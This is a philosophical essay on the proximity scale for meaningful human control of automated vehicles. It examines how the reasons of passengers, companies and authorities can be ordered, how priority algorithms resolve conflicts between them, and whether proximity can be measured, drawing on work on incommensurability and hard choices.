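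Six reasons can stand in 720 different orders. The chain of three reasons that ends with the train and the chain of two that ends with safer roads leave only 60. If the threshold also serves the aim of safer roads, 40 remain. All the remaining orders are consistent with the relation, so choosing one as "the" proximity scale requires something more, such as another criterion or a decision about whose interests to favour.

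The missing comparisons cannot be treated as ties. If the passenger's wish to stop and the speed limit were equally proximal, her plan to catch the train, which is more distal than her wish, would also have to be more distal than the limit. But the plan and the limit have no such connection either. Kozlovski discusses a similar gap in comparisons of value, where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good.

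Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that laws constrain individual plans, a relation that could connect a passenger with a regulator. The council's limit constrains the passenger's plan because it affects how quickly a taxi can get her to the station. But more proximal reasons can also constrain distal ones. If the assistant had replied that there was nowhere to stop, an answer given seconds earlier would have limited a plan she made that morning. Many laws also don't affect a given plan. For example, the Texas rule about school buses makes no difference to a passenger whose taxi never meets one.

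Generality leads to the same difficulty if a "wider range" of actions means a range that contains the other. The wish to go home is more general than the wish to go home along the coast, because every way of going home along the coast satisfies it, and so do other ways. But neither catching the train nor keeping to the speed limit is more general in this sense, since some ways of catching the train break the limit and some ways of keeping to the limit miss the train. An analyst could try to compare the sizes of the two ranges, but she would first have to decide what counts as a separate course of action, such as whether driving slightly more slowly along the same road does.

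### Two axes

The original paper does not rule out an arrangement other than a single order. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio introduce the scale as a "two-dimensional space", but then describe a single ordering from proximal to distal and never say what the two dimensions are. Kozlovski also calls the scale two-dimensional, but takes it to give each reason one proximity value.

Time and complexity might separate the levels, since the paper says that both help to determine proximity. A more useful pair would be whose reason it is and how general it is. Santoni de Sio and colleagues come close to this when they say that proximity relates both agents and their reasons to the system's behaviour, but they place agents and reasons on one line. Separating them would produce a grid, which for the taxi might look like the one below. The entries that were not in the earlier table are also invented.

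| Whose reason | About this manoeuvre | About this journey | About journeys in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Wish to stop | Plan to catch her train | Dislike of motorways |
| Taxi company | Assistant's instruction | Decision to send this taxi | Braking threshold |
| Public authorities | Police officer's hand signal | Closure of the junction for the day | Speed limit; aim of safer roads |

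Every row of the grid has an entry in every column. A single line hides this because it tends to put users near the behaviour and authorities far from it. The police officer who waves a taxi back belongs to the authorities, but his reason concerns the next few seconds. The passenger's dislike of motorways belongs to a user, but it may last a lifetime. A single line has to make one of these reasons more distal than the other, while the grid shows that they differ in both whose reason it is and its timescale.

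The grid still allows some comparisons between different people's reasons. Suppose we rank the rows by distance from the vehicle, with the passenger nearest and the authorities furthest. We could then call one reason more distal than another only if it is at least as far along on both axes and further along on one. The speed limit would be more distal than the passenger's wish to stop, but her dislike of motorways and the officer's hand signal would be unordered. The result is again a partial order, and it depends on a ranking of the rows that would need to be defended.

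A designer might find the grid more useful than the line. With the grid, she could notice, for example, that a taxi obeys the council's speed limit but doesn't respond to a police officer's hand signal. If she classed both as a government's distal reasons, she might conclude that the taxi responds to the authorities and stop checking.

The grid also has problems, because it is not always clear whose reason something is. The assistant works for the taxi company and is carrying out the passenger's request, so his instruction could go in either row. If he also wants to clear the junction for the company's other taxis, the instruction may belong in both. If some reasons are agent-neutral, as Veluwenkamp's argument supposes, they belong to everyone, so the rows cannot separate them. A pedestrian's safety, for example, would appear three times in the same column.

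The columns are also rather coarse. The speed limit and the aim of safer roads share a cell, even though the limit is a step towards the aim. Another column would separate them, and an analyst may need different columns for a different system. The coarseness is less of a problem, because she can usually tell which of two reasons in the same row serves the other.

### Influence that runs backwards

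On the scale, influence runs from distal reasons through proximal ones to the vehicle's behaviour. Behaviour on the road can also change the distal reasons. Mecacci and colleagues discuss a proposal to make automated cars imitate human drivers so that other people can predict what the cars will do. If drivers habitually break the speed limit on a stretch of road, cars that learn from them will break it too.

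Mecacci and colleagues object that manufacturers would then in effect legalise the speeding. Legislators made the rule through a democratic process, and car companies have no authority to suspend it. In this example, thousands of decisions by individual drivers shape the standard that designers build into cars, and that standard weakens the law in practice, so reasons from the proximal end of the scale change what happens at the distal end.

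Pedestrians may adapt as well. Mecacci and colleagues warn that people could get used to automated cars stopping for them and start to cross away from zebra crossings, relying on the emergency brakes. A manufacturer might respond by changing how its cars behave near pedestrians, or a city by changing its rules or roads, even if none of the pedestrians wanted either result.

The school bus incidents in Austin are a real example of the same process. The local school district reported that several Waymo cars had passed stopped buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. In December Waymo told the regulator it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The incident with the remote assistant happened about a month later. The NTSB is investigating it together with the others and intends to issue safety recommendations. The cars' behaviour has therefore already led the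 designers to change the software, and it may change what the authorities ask of the company.

If drivers influence legislators and legislators influence drivers, influence cannot rank one above the other, because an order cannot contain loops. Santoni de Sio and colleagues seem aware of this complication, since they describe the scale as a preliminary model of the "complex reciprocal relations" among the people who might control a system.

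The loop disappears if we note when each reason arose. Drivers' habits this year may influence a law next year, and that law may influence how a car behaves the year after, but no reason influences anything that came before it. Since the scale concerns a particular behaviour, an analyst can consider only the reasons that preceded that behaviour. The engineers' diagrams of how systems are updated also separate changes to a system from the influences on a single manoeuvre.

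If we order reasons by when they arose, though, the drivers' habits in the sequence just described are further from the car's behaviour than the law is, because they came first and acted through it. The usual pairing of drivers with proximal reasons and legislators with distal ones is then wrong for that behaviour. The reasons can still be ordered, but we can no longer tell where a reason belongs from the type of agent who holds it.

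### A frame of reference

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could fairly reply that they claimed much less than a complete ranking, since they offered a frame of reference with optional classes, in which only relative position matters.

This reply answers the objections that the boundary between a plan and a goal is vague and that the engineering versions use different numbers of divisions, because nothing depends on where the boundaries fall. It also answers the objection that the original figure has no remote assistant, since an analyst can add one.

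The reply also highlights the scale's purpose. In the taxi case, even an incomplete order would lead designers to list the six reasons, ask which ones the taxi responds to, and notice that the passenger's plan depends on an assistant being available. They could do all this without deciding whether the plan is more distal than the speed limit.

But the criteria fail to settle relative position in nine of the fifteen pairs. An analyst could deal with this by choosing one criterion to suit her purpose. Someone reconstructing a crash might order the reasons by time, while an engineer looking for the part of the system to change might count the steps between a reason and the manoeuvre. Each would get a complete ranking with some ties, but they would mean different things by "proximal", so they would have to state their criteria before anyone could compare their results.

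The alternative is to accept that the order is partial. The scale would then contain the chains within a person's plan, or between people who act for one another, and any ranking across the chains would be a decision that somebody has to justify. Mecacci and colleagues already treated one ranking this way when they put pedestrians below drivers at the zebra crossing. Accepting a partial order seems better because it keeps the part of the scale that works and does not present a choice between people's interests as a measurement.

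The scale leaves some pairs of reasons unranked, including some that are likely to conflict. A passenger in a hurry and a council that wants slower traffic are likely to want different things from the same taxi, but her plan and the council's limit have no settled order. A designer who wants the taxi to resolve such conflicts by proximity will first have to decide how to rank these reasons.

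## Whether place on the scale decides which reason prevails

Even if designers agreed on how to order all the reasons that bear on a journey by proximity, they would still need a priority rule to decide what the car should do when two of those reasons conflict, and they would have to defend that rule separately. Similarly, ordering the passengers on a sinking ship by age does not determine who should board the lifeboats first unless someone adds a rule such as "youngest first". Someone can agree that a speed limit is more distal than a passenger's wish to hurry and still ask why the limit should prevail.

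### The two-rule algorithm

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote a priority rule as an example for engineers. It has two parts:

1. The car may respond to a reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, the car responds to the most proximal.

Proximal reasons prevail unless they conflict with distal ones. For example, a driver's intention to change lanes prevails unless the manoeuvre conflicts with her plans, the law or a social value.

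Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present putting distal reasons first as one policy among several. They think it favours safety over individual freedom because it gives priority to society's rules. Other algorithms could put some proximal reasons ahead of distal ones and give users more control. So they order reasons by proximity but don't claim that this order alone decides which reason prevails.

People elsewhere in the sociotechnical system can recognise these conflicts, so the car does not have to do so by itself. For example, a legislator who bans manual driving in fog resolves one such conflict in advance.

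### Lucy and John

The algorithm's two fictional drivers are on their way home on a foggy winter night. Lucy has an expensive car with an autopilot, but she is a little afraid of technology and prefers to drive herself, which the car allows. Near a dark alley, the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wrecked car in her lane. She then pulls over to see what has happened.

John, who lives near Lucy, is using his car's autopilot after working late. The car drives slowly around the wreck and starts to pull over. He knows he has a duty to help but does not feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The dashboard warns him that an emergency procedure is about to start. Then the wheel spins freely, the pedals stop working, and the car parks itself with its hazard lights on. It sends out an emergency call, a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help, and he gets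 out.

Lucy's wish to drive by hand passes the first test, so the car follows it. Her intention to keep going straight fails the test once the wreck is in the way, because it conflicts with her more distal plan to get home safely. John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home both conflict with the duty to rescue, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider more general and further away in time than his plan to leave the scene, so the car acts on the duty.

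Lucy's story depends on how much danger counts as a conflict between reasons, which the algorithm doesn't specify. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio remark that in some situations it might be safer to leave the automation in control permanently. They add that this matters only if somebody has a more distal reason against manual driving, such as a government that has banned it. But Lucy already has one, her plan to get home safely. If driving by hand in fog makes a crash more likely, that plan conflicts from the start with her wish to drive, and the car should never have given her the wheel. The car in the story waits until a collision is close, so its designers must have chosen a threshold, and they could not have derived it from the proximity scale.

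The outcome of John's story depends on which reasons the designers include. Many people value the freedom to make their own decisions, even bad ones, and this value is at least as general as a legal duty to rescue. If the designers rank this value as more distal than the duty, the duty fails the first test and the car should not enforce it. If they leave the value out, John has to put on his vest.

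The same is true of the algorithm's preference for safety. Suppose a sleepy driver wants to stop in a lay-by, but her long-standing plan to advance her career requires her to be at a breakfast meeting. Here the proximal reason is the safe one, and the plan would override it. Designers could add road safety as a still more distal reason, but then the safe result would come from their addition.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would probably accept much of this. They say they are not necessarily campaigning for cars that enforce the duty to rescue, and they leave the choice of reasons to normative debate. Kozlovski suggests they do so to avoid committing themselves to, for example, safety over flexibility.

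### A coffee on the way to the airport

The algorithm has a problem even if everyone agrees on the list of reasons and their order. Imagine a passenger on her way to catch a flight who would like to stop for coffee. Stopping would use up the time she needs to reach the airport. But the road authority has already closed the only road that would get her there in time, so she will miss the flight anyway. Assume the closure is the most distal reason, followed by her plan to catch the flight and then her wish for coffee.

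The closure passes the first test because no more distal reason conflicts with it. The flight fails because it conflicts with the closure. The coffee also fails because it conflicts with the flight, so the algorithm, read literally, rules out the coffee even though she cannot catch the flight. This happens because the first rule does not require the more distal reason to have passed the test itself.

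A more distal reason can overrule a plan without making it impossible. If the car could squeeze past the barriers, the passenger could still catch her flight by breaking the law, and the overruled plan would still block the coffee. One might object that an impossible plan is no longer a reason and that a sensible passenger would drop it, but she may not know about the closure.

A small change fixes this. The car goes through the reasons one at a time, starting with the most distal, and adds each one to a set if it can satisfy that reason together with all those already in the set. It then acts on the whole set. In symbols, let *r*₁ be the most distal reason and *A*₀ the empty set. Then *A*ₖ is *A*ₖ₋₁ with *r*ₖ added if the car can satisfy them all together, and otherwise *A*ₖ is *A*ₖ₋₁.

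| Reason, from the most distal | Two-rule algorithm | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Road closure | Passes | Accepted |
| Plan to catch the flight | Fails, because of the closure | Rejected, because of the closure |
| Wish for coffee | Fails, because of the flight | Accepted, because it fits the closure |

The repaired rule also detects conflicts among three or more reasons that are compatible in pairs. Suppose the road is open, the airport is 40 kilometres away, the speed limit is 80 kilometres per hour, and check-in closes in 35 minutes. The drive takes 30 minutes at the limit, and a coffee takes ten. Coffee and the flight are compatible if the car speeds, since the trip with the stop takes 34 minutes at 100 kilometres per hour. Coffee and the speed limit are compatible if she misses the flight. Because the coffee conflicts with neither of the more distal reasons on its own, the two-rule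 algorithm allows the stop, and the car must then either speed or miss the flight. The repaired rule accepts the limit and the flight first and then rejects the coffee, because the car cannot satisfy all three.

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) defines three ways of reasoning with ranked norms, called Greedy, Reduction and Optimization. Designers must therefore choose a procedure even when their ranking is complete. Optimization rejects any argument that relies on a norm outside the "maximal obeyable set", which is close to the idea behind the repaired rule.

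### A value that conflicts with almost every journey

The repaired rule still gives every accepted reason an absolute veto over the reasons below it. This works for a closed road, which rules out a few routes, but not for a very broad value. Suppose the most distal reason is that nobody should be put at risk. Every journey puts somebody at some risk, so a car that accepts this reason rejects every plan to go anywhere. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, and one similarly said that a car that gave priority to zero risk might not move at all.

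Engineers who work on "rulebooks" treat conflict as a matter of degree. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) defines a rulebook for self-driving cars as a set of driving rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible course of events violates it. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how to compare two trajectories that both break rules of the highest priority. The better trajectory is the one with the lower score for its worst violation at that level. If the scores are equal, the comparison moves down to the next level.

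With scores, the car can always find a least bad option, but that option might still be to stay in the garage. If the top rule measures total risk, a parked car gets the best score, and the lower rules never affect the choice. The rules therefore have to be narrower. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives examples such as keeping clear of pedestrians, obeying the speed limit and reaching the goal. Every trajectory that keeps the required distance from pedestrians does equally well on that rule, so the car can use the lower rules to choose among them.

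Replacing "no risk" with a definite distance is therefore what allows the car onto the road. Somebody has to choose that distance by deciding how much risk is acceptable, and safety's position on the proximity scale doesn't help with that decision. The most general reasons, which the scale puts at the distal end, are also the hardest to use as vetoes, because they conflict to some degree with almost everything.

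### Crossing a solid line

The algorithm must also handle cases where the distal reason should give way, such as when a car crosses a solid line to avoid a collision. Mecacci and colleagues consider this swerve acceptable and even desirable. But the intention to swerve is about as proximal as a reason can be, and it conflicts with a traffic law, which is more distal. If those are the only two reasons on the list, the algorithm requires the car to stay in its lane and crash.

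The repaired rule gives the right result if designers add the value of not hurting people and place it above the law. The car then accepts the value, rejects the line and accepts the swerve. The original scale does not clearly support this placement, since it puts values and norms together at the distal end. Safety outranks the line because it matters more in this situation. Its greater age and generality could be used to argue that it is more distal, but they are poor guides to how much a reason matters. Freedom of movement is also older and more general than any road marking, and few people would let an impatient driver cross the line for its sake.

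The repaired rule also discards too much. Mecacci and colleagues require a human driver's violation to be no more serious than necessary. Once the car has rejected the law about the line, it has no reason left on its list to return to its lane quickly. A rulebook can handle this better. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* assumes that a car may have to break rules "for a greater cause", and pays particular attention to how it should behave when it does. If the score for crossing the line rises with the distance and time spent on the wrong side, the car will choose the smallest crossing that avoids the collision.

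The right answer is less clear when there is no imminent collision. Suryana and colleagues asked experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. One expert treated safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, while another thought overtaking could be safer because it would disrupt traffic less. Both answers appeal to safety, so the rank of safety doesn't show which one is right. Suryana and colleagues also found that the experts often put practical concerns ahead of the law, and concluded that a fixed hierarchy of reasons would be difficult to implement.

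### The zebra crossing

Mecacci and colleagues (2023) apply a different rule to their zebra-crossing pyramid, which has pedestrians on level 1, drivers on level 2, vehicle designers on level 3 and the road authority on level 4. The system should follow the lowest level that complies with the reasons of the levels above it. A higher level counts only if it complies with everything above it.

An analyst applies the rule from the top down. The road authority has nobody above it, so it always complies. The designers comply if their reasons fit the authority's. The driver complies if the driver's reasons fit those of everyone higher up who complies, and the same test applies to the pedestrian, who is below the driver. The system then follows the reasons of the lowest level that complies.

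| Situation | Levels that comply | Level the system follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses lawfully and the driver is content to stop | All four | Pedestrian | The car stops |
| The driver refuses to stop for a lawful pedestrian | Pedestrian, designers, authority | Pedestrian | The car rejects the driver's input and stops |
| A pedestrian blocks the traffic on purpose | Driver, designers, authority | Driver | The driver can honk, steer carefully around the pedestrian or let the car respond as programmed |

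The pedestrian who blocks the traffic loses influence over the car, but the driver still may not run him over, because safety is one of the values at level 4.

This rule avoids the coffee problem. The impatient driver's wish conflicts with the pedestrian's, but the law has already overridden it, so it no longer counts. Under the 2020 algorithm, the driver's wish would have blocked the pedestrian's anyway. The car would still have stopped, because the law requires it, but it would not have been responding to the pedestrian.

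Pedestrians and drivers have similar proximity, and Mecacci and colleagues put them on different levels only through a moral decision to favour pedestrians. That decision does not affect what the car does in any of the three situations. If drivers were on level 1 and pedestrians on level 2, the car would still stop for the lawful pedestrian, whether or not the driver was willing, and would still let the driver deal with the pedestrian blocking the road. Traffic law determines the outcome in all three situations, because in each it puts either the driver or the pedestrian in the wrong.

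The order of the two levels matters when both people are acting lawfully. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross a shared street, a driver wants to keep going, and the law gives neither of them priority. The driver complies with levels 3 and 4, so the pedestrian would have to comply with the driver's reasons, but does not. Taken literally, the rule makes the lower level give way in such a conflict, so the system follows the driver. Putting pedestrians at the bottom therefore harms the people it was meant to favour.

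Designers could fix this by swapping the levels or by adding a rule that pedestrians go first when both parties are within the law. They could also leave the two groups unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* describes rulebooks in which two rules can be ranked, equivalent or incomparable. Treating pedestrians and drivers as equivalent would represent their similar proximity more accurately, but the car would then need another way to decide who goes first.

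Mecacci and colleagues discuss an objection that resembles the problem of broad values. Pedestrians always have an interest in cars not speeding, so drivers might never be free to choose their speed. They reply that people value other things besides safety, and that a system could allow some speeding where safety is less at risk. This compromise is reasonable but does not follow from their rule. A speeding driver does not comply with the road authority at level 4 unless the authority has agreed to tolerate the speeding. Since Mecacci and colleagues deny manufacturers the authority to legalise speeding, the permission would have to come from the top of the pyramid.

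### What the order contributes

A designer can implement opposite policies with the same reasons in the same order on the scale by changing only the direction in which the car considers them. In the airport example with the open road, the repaired rule worked from the most distal reason to the most proximal, and the passenger kept to the speed limit, caught her flight and went without coffee. If the car starts with the most proximal reason, it accepts the coffee, then the flight, and then has to reject the speed limit. She gets both the coffee and the flight, but travels at 100 kilometres per hour.

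The two papers describe their rules differently, though the rules have much the same structure. Both rules start with the most proximal reason and let distal reasons veto it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that the 2020 algorithm seems to privilege safety over individual freedom. The 2023 paper recommends prioritizing proximal agents as far as possible to protect their freedom, autonomy and dignity. The more vetoes there are, the more such a rule looks like a policy of safety rather than freedom.

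Priorities can also change while proximity stays the same. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, treats its rankings of rules only as reference baselines, because different situations call for different priorities. An emergency vehicle on duty may put progress ahead of some road rules, so an ambulance might briefly drive against traffic. The ambulance driver's wish to get through is no more distal than a commuter's. A defender of the scale could reply that the law often exempts ambulances, so there is no conflict with a distal reason. This is a good reply where such an exemption exists, but the legislators who wrote the exemption had to decide that saving a patient was worth the risk.

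Legitimacy also explains the authority of law better than distance from the car does. Mecacci and colleagues appeal to the legitimacy of the speed limit when they object to cars that imitate speeding drivers. Their argument would apply equally to a limit that came into force this morning, but not to a carmaker's policy from thirty years ago.

There is still a case for starting with the most proximal reason. The person closest to the behaviour often knows most about the situation and has most to lose from it, so it makes sense to let her decide unless someone has good grounds to overrule her. Political theorists defend a similar principle, subsidiarity, under which higher authorities should leave to lower ones whatever the lower ones can do well. This argument supports a default, but it does not show that every more distal reason should have a veto. It also fails when the person closest to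 the behaviour is distracted, as the Tesla driver was in 2016.

Once designers have decided which reasons count, how much risk amounts to a conflict, which exceptions to allow and whom to favour in a tie, the scale gives them an order in which to check the reasons. Checking them in order makes designers less likely to forget the road authority or the pedestrian. But they could also use a plain list of priorities, as the rulebook engineers do, and they would have to defend that list with the same moral arguments.

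Some of the later engineering work on tracking does not use proximity to resolve conflicts. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) leaves how to weigh conflicting reasons to future research. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) assign adjustable weights to a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, and score each possible trajectory by how well it serves all three. In their simulation, a small change in the weights can change which trajectory wins, and Suryana and colleagues do not say which weights would be ethically right.

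## Whether proximity can be given a number

Designers who weight the reasons of a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist assume that they can say how much one reason counts against another. Kozlovski argues that often nobody can say this. The same objection applies to the proximity scale, because designers who gave each reason a "proximity value" might be inventing a unit for something that has none.

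### Law or the clarinet

Joseph Raz, whose work on norms helped to extend the scale beyond individuals, described a man who has to choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Raz thought that even if neither career was better than the other, nobody could seriously believe that two such different lives had exactly the same value.

A simple test supports him. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies it to someone choosing between accountancy and music. If the two jobs were equally good, an extra $500 a year should make accountancy the better choice. But someone torn between the jobs would probably still be torn. The jobs were therefore not equally good, and neither was better.

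The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that a person may be unable to rank two options even when they lack no relevant information. Her example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You are the authority on that, so there is no hidden fact left to discover. Yet whipped cream might improve the pie without making it tastier to you than the sorbet.

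Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". The reasons for two options make neither one better, nor do they make the two equally good. Following Raz, Kozlovski thinks this happens all the time, because people usually have several options that reason permits but does not require. Kozlovski takes tracking to require that a system identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result. A system could identify and weigh the reasons perfectly and still find no best action.

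### The missing unit

Two things are incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement. We can compare the volumes of two cylinders exactly, but, as Kozlovski puts it, there is no unit called the "Justone" for measuring justice. (Raz used "incommensurable" for the relation between the two careers, where neither is better and they are not equal.)

We can still make some comparisons without a unit. A policy of rejecting immigrants because of their names is less just than a fair quota, even though there is no unit of justice for measuring the difference. The idea comes from Greek mathematics. According to *Incommensurable Values* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007), the Greeks could see that a square's diagonal was longer than its side, but without irrational numbers they could not say exactly how much longer.

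Kozlovski's main example against the scale is a mutiny. Soldiers have rebelled over unpaid wages, bad conditions or an extended term of service, and their commanding officer has to respond. Historically, officers have done everything from negotiating with the rebels to executing them. The right response depends on what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and the officer has to trade justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Engineers could build a system that gave each consideration a precise weight, labelled that weight a proximity value and calculated the ideal response. Kozlovski thinks the idea is plainly absurd. More information or computing power would not help, because several responses are defensible and none is best.

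The example is a convincing objection to weighing reasons by formula, but it is less clearly about proximity. An officer who knew exactly how closely each reason bore on the decision would still not know whether to punish the soldiers or negotiate with them.

### Places and times in a race

Suppose three runners finish a race in 50, 51 and 70 seconds. Their places form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Their times form a cardinal scale, which also gives amounts, so they show that the second runner finished one second behind the first and 19 seconds ahead of the third.

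Cardinal scales also differ in which ratios are meaningful. Four metres is twice as long as two metres, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Ratios of temperature differences are still meaningful, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice the rise from 20 to 25.

On a numbered proximity scale, a driver's intention to change lanes might be 1, her plan to get home 2 and the speed limit 3. If the numbers are only ordinal, 1, 5 and 100 would do just as well. The driver's two reasons add up to the same number as the speed limit in the first set, but to only 6 in the second, where the speed limit is 100. Both sets represent the same order, so the sums are meaningless.

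Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two-rule algorithm gives the same result with either set because it uses only the order. Kozlovski takes the algorithm's search for the most proximal reason as evidence that the scale relies on numerical values, since the system has to measure reasons against one another. But the system can compare reasons without assigning them numbers, just as a teacher can find the tallest of three children by standing them back to back.

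### What the scale's authors wrote

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly describe the scale as an order, in which only relative position matters and proximity is not an absolute value. They also write that reasons are "ordered in a scale", a phrase that Kozlovski quotes to support the opposite reading.

But Kozlovski's cardinal reading has a basis in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own paper. They also say that designers need "an appropriate unit of measure", discuss what "kind of magnitude" the proximity value represents, and make that value the main variable in their algorithm. In the example of the vehicle on Mars, they say that what matters is the "relative distance" between the reasons and the response. Distances are defined on a scale like Celsius but not on an ordinal scale. In their later paper on mixed traffic, Mecacci and colleagues explicitly call proximity a unit of measurement.

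The ordinal reading is more charitable and fits the algorithm better. The mentions of units seem to be loose wording, since neither paper defines a unit or calculates any reason's proximity value.

According to Kozlovski, if the proximity value is a cardinal score, then all reasons are commensurable, and a system can tell whether one reason's "proximity/weight/importance" is greater than another's. The quoted phrase equates proximity with importance, but a measure of proximity need not measure importance. Proximity in time, for example, can be measured in minutes. If a passenger decided to go home four hours ago and asked to stop two minutes ago, her plan is 120 times as old as her request, but we can't infer from this which matters more. Mecacci and colleagues distinguished proximity from importance when they favoured pedestrians over similarly proximal drivers at the zebra crossing.

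The objection is stronger when designers try to combine time with complexity, the other factor that is supposed to determine proximity. Suppose a passenger formed a wish half an hour ago that contains one simple intention, and ten minutes ago she made a plan that contains four. To combine both factors into one number, a designer has to decide how many minutes should count as much as one intention.

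| | Age | Simple intentions | Total if each counts as 1 minute | Total if each counts as 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 minutes | 4 | 14 | 50 |
| Wish | 30 minutes | 1 | 31 | 40 |

The plan is more proximal if each intention counts as one minute, but the wish is more proximal if each counts as ten. Such an exchange rate between minutes and intentions is the sort of manufactured unit that Kozlovski objects to, and here the choice of rate changes the order of the reasons as well as their measured proximity. The ordinal reading, which ranks reasons without measuring them, avoids the problem only when time and complexity give the same order or when the designer uses just one of them.

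### Conflicts within one level

A rule that gives distal reasons a veto is a case of what the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists trumping as one form of incommensurability. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm therefore does not require all reasons to share a unit, though it rests on a very strong claim about which ones matter.

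The algorithm cannot even rank two reasons on the same level. A city might value both clean air and quiet streets. A driverless taxi there can take its passenger home by driving 5 kilometres along a residential street or 7 along a main road. The shorter route reduces energy use and tyre wear, while the longer one disturbs fewer people's sleep. Neither value is more distal than the other, so the scale does not rank them.

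Asking the passenger would not help under the two-rule algorithm. Her wish conflicts with quiet if she prefers the street, and with clean air if she prefers the main road. Both values are more distal than her wish, so the first rule rejects it either way. The repaired rule, which accepts compatible reasons one at a time from the distal end, does produce a route. But it has to start with one of the two values, and that value determines the route. The order in which a programmer lists the two values could therefore decide a question of city policy.

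An analyst might break the deadlock by finding out which value the city adopted first. That would produce a complete order, but a few months between the adoption dates is no reason to prefer clean air to sleep.

The same problem arises between people. Suppose two automated cars reach the last free charging point together. One is taking a man to a funeral and the other a woman to a job interview. Both made their plans yesterday, and no law gives either of them priority. If their claims were exactly equal, a slightly better job would give the woman the stronger claim, but surely it doesn't. A lottery might still be fair to both passengers, but that wouldn't show that their reasons are equally strong.

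### Explaining the choice

Underdetermination also makes tracing harder, because someone responsible for a system may have to explain what it did. Kozlovski imagines an AI system that recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another. If the doctor asks why, the system might cite the first patient's age. But there are also reasons to choose the second patient, and the reasons as a whole do not determine who should get the organ. The doctor therefore cannot defend the choice to the second patient's family by citing only the first patient's age.

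Kozlovski thinks such an explanation might still be enough for blame, since it could show that the decision did not rest on a clearly bad reason. But it does not enable a person to justify the decision or recognise it as an expression of her own values. Residents who complain about taxis at night would be in a similar position to the second patient's family. They already know their street is the shorter route. They want to know why saving energy mattered more than their sleep, and the answer may be that somebody had to choose.

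### Making the comparison more precise

Kozlovski describes two ways of choosing, one of which treats underdetermination as vagueness. For example, it may be vague whether Alex is balder than Bobby because "balder" has more than one legitimate meaning. The remedy, which philosophers call "precisification", is to pick one of those meanings and use it to settle the comparison.

For the taxi, the vague phrase might be "the better route for the city". One precise version would be the shorter route by day and the quieter route after eleven at night. Another would switch at nine. Both are reasonable, and they differ only for journeys between nine and eleven. Designers would have to write down which version they used so that others could challenge it. A regulator would probably have to choose one for everyone, or taxis from two manufacturers would follow different policies on the same street.

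Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that people may tighten a vague concept arbitrarily, but she denies that vagueness makes hard choices hard. If it did, it would be fine to resolve them arbitrarily, and she thinks that how the options compare never by itself makes it acceptable to settle a hard choice by tossing a coin. John Broome, who defends the vagueness view, replies that vague comparisons can still be important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to a principle he relies on, but also a simpler argument for his view, which is that everyone already accepts that some evaluative words are vague.

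If Broome is right, designers may pick any reasonable version as long as they apply it consistently, but if Chang is right, an arbitrary choice between nine and eleven hides a decision about the city's priorities. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz combine the two approaches in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They look for vagueness at the design, training and deployment stages of an AI system, use Chang's theory to illustrate the resulting dilemmas, and propose both social and technical commitments in response.

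### Committing to an option

Chang holds that options in a hard choice are "on a par". They are comparable, and the difference between them is real but favours neither. A person can commit to an option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may make philosophy the right career for herself, while somebody else could commit to the financial security of law. People can also drift into an option without committing to it. Chang writes that "law schools are populated with drifters", and she considers drifting rational too.

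A car cannot make this commitment for its passenger. Chang argues that a machine may predict how we would commit but cannot commit for us, according to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She therefore wants designers to build systems that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. She told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that this would be expensive, but that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values (*Ruth Chang*, 2026). Kozlovski also suggests flagging such cases, but warns that a system that refuses to recommend an option in them could become very hard to use if they are common.

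In traffic, whether people can be consulted depends on how much time there is. There is time to ask someone about a taxi's route before it leaves, but not to consult anyone in the second before a collision. People would have to make commitments for those cases in advance, and for whole classes of cases at once.

They would also have to decide who makes the commitment. The passenger can commit to a quiet journey for her own sake, but the choice also affects the street's residents. Kozlovski suggests that companies and societies can make commitments too. This needs more argument, because the commitments Chang describes are internal acts of one person's will, which need no one else's recognition and can be withdrawn a moment later. A traffic policy has to be public and last long enough for engineers to build cars that follow it.

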